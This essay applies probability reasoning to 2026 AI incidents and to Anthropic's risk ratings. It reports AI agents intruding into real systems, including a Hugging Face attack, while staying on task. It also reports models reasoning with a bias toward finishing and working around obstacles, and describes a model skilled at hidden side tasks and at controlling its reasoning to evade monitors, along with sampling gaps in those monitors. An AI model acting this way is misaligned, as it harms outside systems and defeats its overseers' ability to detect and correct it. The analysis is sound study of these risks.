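Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the Hugging Face attack should have surprised nobody who had read about AI risk, and found it hard to understand people who changed their estimates because of it. His position is coherent for anyone who really had expected the attack, because an event that someone was nearly sure would happen can barely change their estimate of the risk.

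But many people who expected an attack expected it eventually, not necessarily by July 2026. If an attack by then was 60% likely under fast AI progress and 15% likely under slow progress, its occurrence favours fast progress by a likelihood ratio of 4. These people could keep almost the same estimate of whether AI will cause a catastrophe but have good reason to expect one sooner.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes a similar shift. Its author, who works for an AI safety organisation, had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, but now considers a serious loss of control the default outcome unless society responds strongly. The essay gives no new figure, but if the estimate rose from 10% to 40%, for example, that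 would take a likelihood ratio of 6. Such a change would be justified only if the author had previously given an attack like this at most a 25% chance. This is believable, since the author recalls thinking it ridiculous that an AI might escape from a test.

The essay attributes part of the change to how vivid the attack was. Vividness has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the attack would have felt just as real if it were no evidence about future catastrophes. A vivid attack can still lead someone to notice that their old estimate was badly reasoned. Correcting that mistake is sensible, but it isn't an update on the attack, and they could have made the same correction the year before.

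People should not expect evidence to raise their estimate on average, which limits how likely they can consider such increases. They should think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, and at most 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. If someone with an estimate of 10% had thought an attack like this 80% likely and knew it would move them to 40%, their estimate should already have been at least 32% (80% of 40%).

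The direction of an update can be predictable even though the average update is zero. If catastrophe is possible only once very capable agents exist, and they have an 80% chance of arriving, then a 10% risk today becomes 12.5% if they arrive and zero if they never do. A person with these beliefs should expect to raise their estimate, but only by a factor of 1.25.

Another defence of people who keep becoming more worried is that the world may be in a slowly changing regime that they can only learn about gradually. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a dangerous regime in which 60% of quarters bring an intrusion, compared with 15% in a safe one. Each quarter with an intrusion has a likelihood ratio of 4, so three in a row raise the estimate from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%. Each rise can seem predictable in hindsight, but by the forecaster's own figures each intrusion was less likely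 than not, with a chance of 20% before the first, 29% before the second and 44% before the third.

I find this defence convincing for a single run of rises. It doesn't justify expecting an estimate to rise on average, and the forecaster in the example would have put the chance of three intrusions in a row at only 2.5%. Someone whose estimates keep rising on one question after another probably starts with estimates that are too low.

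Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a sign that rogue AI was less dangerous than feared. Alexander compared this to judging a hurricane by its first cloud. A mild first case is likely whether or not severe ones will follow, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In July Anthropic took comfort from the fact that its models had only pursued the task they were given. It described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in the models' own aims or conduct.

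An intrusion in which an agent stays on task is weaker evidence of hidden goals than an intrusion that serves such goals, but it can still make hidden goals more likely. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model has a 2% chance of having hidden goals, an 18% chance of being reckless in pursuing its tasks, and an 80% chance of being well behaved. Suppose also that the chance of an intrusion in which the model stays on task is 10% if it has hidden goals, 20% if it is reckless, and 1% if it is well behaved. After one such intrusion, the probabilities become 4% for hidden goals, 78% for recklessness, and 17% for good behavior. Hidden goals are now less likely relative to recklessness, but both are more likely than before, and the model is much less likely to be well behaved.

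Anthropic had also inferred from the models' written reasoning that they sincerely thought the internet was simulated. In August, a group of US representatives asked in a letter whether transcripts alone could support such a claim (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Transcripts alone offer little support for it, because a model that sincerely believed the internet was simulated would write much the same thing as one that had talked itself into the idea.

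Anthropic then ran experiments to distinguish the two. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the victims were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and said that the company should not have made such strong claims in July.

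Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. In replays, it kept engaging with the real company 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when Anthropic added proof that the company was genuine. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clear instructions could therefore greatly reduce this model's hazard, at least in similar situations.

People also disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack showed that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, doesn't work. Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought it didn't show this, because he suspected that some of the models had never received such training. If he is right, those models would have been equally likely to behave as they did whether or not the training works. The intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July are better evidence of whether the training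 works, because all the models involved had been through their normal safety training.

In July, Anthropic drew some optimism from the research model, the newest of the three, because it stopped by itself once it realised that its victim was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from the same point, it stopped about 5.5% of the time. The optimism was reasonable on the evidence available in July, because a model that stops 90% of the time is 16 times as likely to stop in a single run as one that stops 5.5% of the time.

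## How Anthropic's risk rating moved from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic began publishing a rating of the danger from its own models' misbehaviour in October 2025, nine months before it started searching its records for intrusions. The rating is a phrase, such as "very low", rather than a number. Anthropic raised it twice in 2026 as precursors arrived.

The rated risk is *misalignment in high-stakes settings*. A model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic concentrates on tampering that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by roughly half or more, such as from 2% to 3%. A "very low" rating means that such tampering is very unlikely, which doesn't imply that the chance of a catastrophe is very low.

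### The ratings and the reasons for them

| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

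In the first report, Anthropic (2025) based its case on four points: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it seemed to have no consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models that had caused no such trouble, and the company had some monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially, but did not say by how much. It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the paths to harm well enough to agree on one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might face later.

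The first support for the rating had already weakened by February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. The rating stayed the same. Readers can't tell whether better monitoring made up for the weaker support or the risk rose but stayed within the range that "very low" covers.

METR reviewed the February case, which Anthropic also set out in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without any major incidents or dramatic displays of new abilities.

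A few weeks without a major incident are only modest evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer gives a 10% chance to a dangerous regime in which a major incident happens in 5% of weeks, and assumes that none would happen otherwise. After five weeks without an incident, that chance falls to 7.9%. If only one incident in five would come to light, it falls to 9.6% after five weeks with none reported. Detection did prove to be a problem, since nobody noticed the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. The intrusion happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but it makes the lack of known incidents less reassuring than it seemed in March.

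The April rating rose even though Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that harm requires a model to attempt something harmful and then succeed. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and worked with less supervision. If a new model is 30% less likely to make an attempt but twice as likely to succeed, the risk rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4).

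Anthropic also gave less weight to the clean record of earlier models, because ability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. The invented company made the same adjustment when it discounted site-years from an older agent. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors minor for Mythos Preview but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

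Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" on 14 August, after the intrusions. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card published with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic repeated the rating and attributed the rise to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

These ratings are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed what it was rating. In February the threat included innocent mistakes a model might make in a high-stakes situation. The April and August definitions did not cover "honest mistakes". Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to a narrower danger, and the rise would probably have been at least as large under the February definition.

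### The sum behind the August rating

The August report, which runs to 186 pages, treats the total risk from misalignment as the sum of three parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets them out. The first is the risk from misalignment that arises by accident and acts through one of eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic lists, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. The second is the risk from accidental misalignment that acts in some other way. The third is the risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose.

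Anthropic then divides the first part into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to think exists, such as the models' habit of working around obstacles. The other two are severe kinds that it may have missed. One is pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and the other is context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. For each kind,

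risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The LessWrong post collects the level that Anthropic gives to each term:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

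The intrusions are relevant to several of these. They are examples of known misalignment. Anthropic judged that this kind does little catastrophic harm, but cautioned that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident with Mythos 5. The attack on Hugging Face also made Anthropic less confident that severe, pervasive misalignment would appear only if somebody deliberately trained a model that way.

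Anthropic concluded that the itemised argument probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of the argument as a whole. This can be sound reasoning, because most of the items depend on the same assumption, Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. If they were good at it, the absence of evidence for serious misalignment would mean much less.

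Suppose the itemised risks add up to 0.08% if that assumption is true, and the real risk is 5% if it is false. With a 2% chance that it is false, the overall risk is

0.98 × 0.08% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.18%

More than half of this total comes from the small chance that the argument fails. If the incidents raise that chance from 2% to 4%, the total rises to 0.28%, about 1.55 times as high as before, even though none of the itemised risks has changed. I think Anthropic was right to raise the rating on these grounds. But an assumption could also have failed before August, so if the earlier ratings left out that chance, part of the rise corrects an omission.

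The next model, Mythos 5.1, provided a more direct test of the assumption. Anthropic found that it was among the most capable models the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, and left the rating at "low". In the example, raising the chance of a failed assumption from 4% to 6% would increase the total by another 35%, and the label could easily stay the same.

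Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This is correct if both labels use the same scale. In that case, "very low" can describe only the itemised part, and Anthropic did not need extra uncertainty to rate the whole "low".

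Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving, since it had missed the intrusions until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic's argument here is a chain. A model that wants to cause harm will probably have to try many times, some attempts will happen where a monitor is watching, and the company will catch at least one and respond. One of its monitors reads a 25% sample of potentially important actions in common coding tools. If it recognised half of the harmful actions it read, it would catch 12.5% of attempts. The chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would then be

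1 − 0.875¹⁰ = 74%

For 40 attempts it would be 99.5%. These figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of detection. If all the attempts happen where nobody is watching, more attempts don't make detection more likely. The intrusions came close to this, because Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of its test transcripts. Mowshowitz points out that the monitoring of Anthropic's own staff has similar gaps, which a model might be able to predict. A METR staff member looked for weaknesses in the monitors and found several new ones, though Anthropic considered none as severe as those it already knew about.

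His broadest complaint is that Anthropic drew up the list of eight pathways itself and then explained why each one was under control, so its success with those eight is poor evidence of how it would handle a pathway it had not listed. The reactor record supports him, since many real precursors followed paths that the NRC's models had left out.

The report left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. That is a legitimate update, though a reader who had expected weak arguments should have updated less. He would call the risk at least "low" and leans towards "medium", but he considered the report a moderately positive sign overall because Anthropic had disclosed failures it could have kept private.

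### Eleven months without a filter

In August, Anthropic again raised its risk rating, this time for known types of biological and chemical weapons. Since May 2025, it had used classifiers to stop its more capable models from helping anyone build such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers were missing from one stream of traffic until April 2026. The traffic came from contractors who gave feedback on the models' answers, and it was labeled as internal use. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the classifiers.

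Nobody is known to have misused the gap. It is a precursor, like the frozen valves at Maine Yankee, and its score depends on how much protection was lost and how much exposure there was during the failure.

Suppose the contractors made up 0.1% of all users and were as likely as anyone else to want a weapon, and that the classifiers normally stop 90% of dangerous help. Each contractor would then pose ten times the usual risk without the classifiers. Total risk would be 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10, or 1.009 times what it would have been with the classifiers on for everyone, so the gap by itself would have added less than 1%.

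The gap matters more as evidence that there may be others than for the damage it did directly, as long as the company doesn't know how many similar mistakes remain. Anthropic's main worry was also that there may be other gaps. If the company had assumed that 1% of traffic lacked filters and now thinks the figure is 5%, its risk estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.45 times the fully filtered level, an increase of 33%.

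Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, links this change to the discovery of the missing filter. Revising the old rating was right because the filter was already missing in February, so the danger was higher then than Anthropic realised. Showing a rise from "very low" in February to "low" in August would have wrongly suggested that the risk had increased, when Anthropic had only detected an existing problem.

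The same reasoning applies to misalignment. The first intrusion happened in January, before the February report, and at least one more happened in April. Part of the August increase therefore corrects ratings that were too low when Anthropic published them. The rest reflects newer models and other changes. A revised February rating for misalignment would have helped readers separate the correction from the rest of the increase.

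### How large a multiplier "low" implies

Anthropic has not attached probabilities to its labels, so the move from "very low" to "low" has no definite size. If, for example, "very low" meant 0.01% to 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.09% to 0.11%, a factor of about 1.2, or from 0.01% to 1%, a factor of 100.

The two-regime model gives a better idea of what the incidents could justify. Say a developer gives a 10% chance to a dangerous regime whose hazard rate is 100 times that of the safe one. How far it should move depends on how much likelier the incidents were under the dangerous regime:

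| Likelihood ratio of the incidents | Chance of the dangerous regime afterwards | Multiplier for the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 31% | 2.9 |

A ratio of 2 would suit someone who thinks many ordinary models would do the same when a badly configured test leaves them on the open internet, and 4 would suit someone who thinks most would stop. Either way, the right multiplier is far below 10.

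Multipliers of this size often leave a label unchanged. If the estimate was equally likely to be anywhere in its tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, a multiplier of 1.7 would push it into the next range about 24% of the time, and a multiplier of 2.9 about 46% of the time. Two developers could therefore make the same correct update, but only one would announce a higher rating. In April, Anthropic avoided this problem by adding "but higher than for previous models", so readers could see that the risk estimate had risen even though the label stayed the same.

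Anthropic does give numerical estimates for novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports that it puts the chance that a given potential attacker makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall range he quotes is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten potential attackers.

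Anthropic calls this risk low, but few readers would guess from that word how large the expected damage is. The top of the range is a 0.2% yearly chance of an event at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. The expected damage would match that of a 2% yearly chance of another COVID-19. Anthropic says that even a 1% chance could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

The numbers are rough, with a 400-fold gap between the ends of the range, so a warning that justified tripling the estimate would leave most of the new range inside the old one. But critics can dispute specific numbers. Mowshowitz thinks the chances of an attempt and of use are both much too low. If each should be twice as high, the total is four times as high. Anyone can check that calculation, which wouldn't be possible if the disagreement were between "low" and "medium".

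Anthropic's policy also sets a numerical threshold for automated research. It treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI contributed, as an early warning if AI caused it. On 1 September, Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling of this kind. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October. That estimate matches the threshold's figure, but METR's range was wide and the threshold also requires showing that AI was the cause.

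It is unclear when Anthropic raised its verbal rating for automated research. The rating was "very low" in the February table and "low" by August, when Anthropic held it with less confidence than before because the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. But the blog post on the August report lists only two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, and describes automated research as staying at "low". Anthropic may have raised the rating between the two reports, or the post may be mistaken.

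### When a developer has to look again

Under its policy, Anthropic expects to publish a full risk report every three to six months, and each new model's system card explains whether the model changes the latest assessment. This timetable means that Anthropic will reassess the risk even if nothing alarming happens, but it can be slow. If the hazard doubled every 4.7 months, as in the earlier example based on AISI's trend, it would grow 2.4-fold between reports six months apart. The August report covered the company's models and actions only up to 15 July, although Anthropic considered later disclosures when setting its rating.

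The alternative is to decide in advance which events will trigger which responses. Mowshowitz wants more such commitments. For one of the eight pathways, Anthropic said it could add stronger protections if necessary, and he asks how it would know when they were necessary. He expects developers to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing one. That flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes a rating less informative because outsiders can't tell whether the danger or the rule has changed.

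Outside reviewers can help with this if they see the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The August report had no comparable outside review at publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

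A developer can also act on a warning before settling on a new estimate. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model probably has them, but it can be enough to justify a delay. If a delay costs $100 million and would prevent an accident costing $20 billion, it is worthwhile once the chance of that accident exceeds 0.5%. A rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would change the decision, even though "low" could describe both figures.

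Outsiders should be careful about inferring danger from decisions like these. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 either, although it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that it might be too dangerous to release, or simply specialised for internal work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. If so, the decision not to release Model 2 is almost no evidence of danger. The same is true of the stronger protections for Opus 4, which Anthropic had planned in advance. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily inside the company, where most of Anthropic's eight pathways begin.
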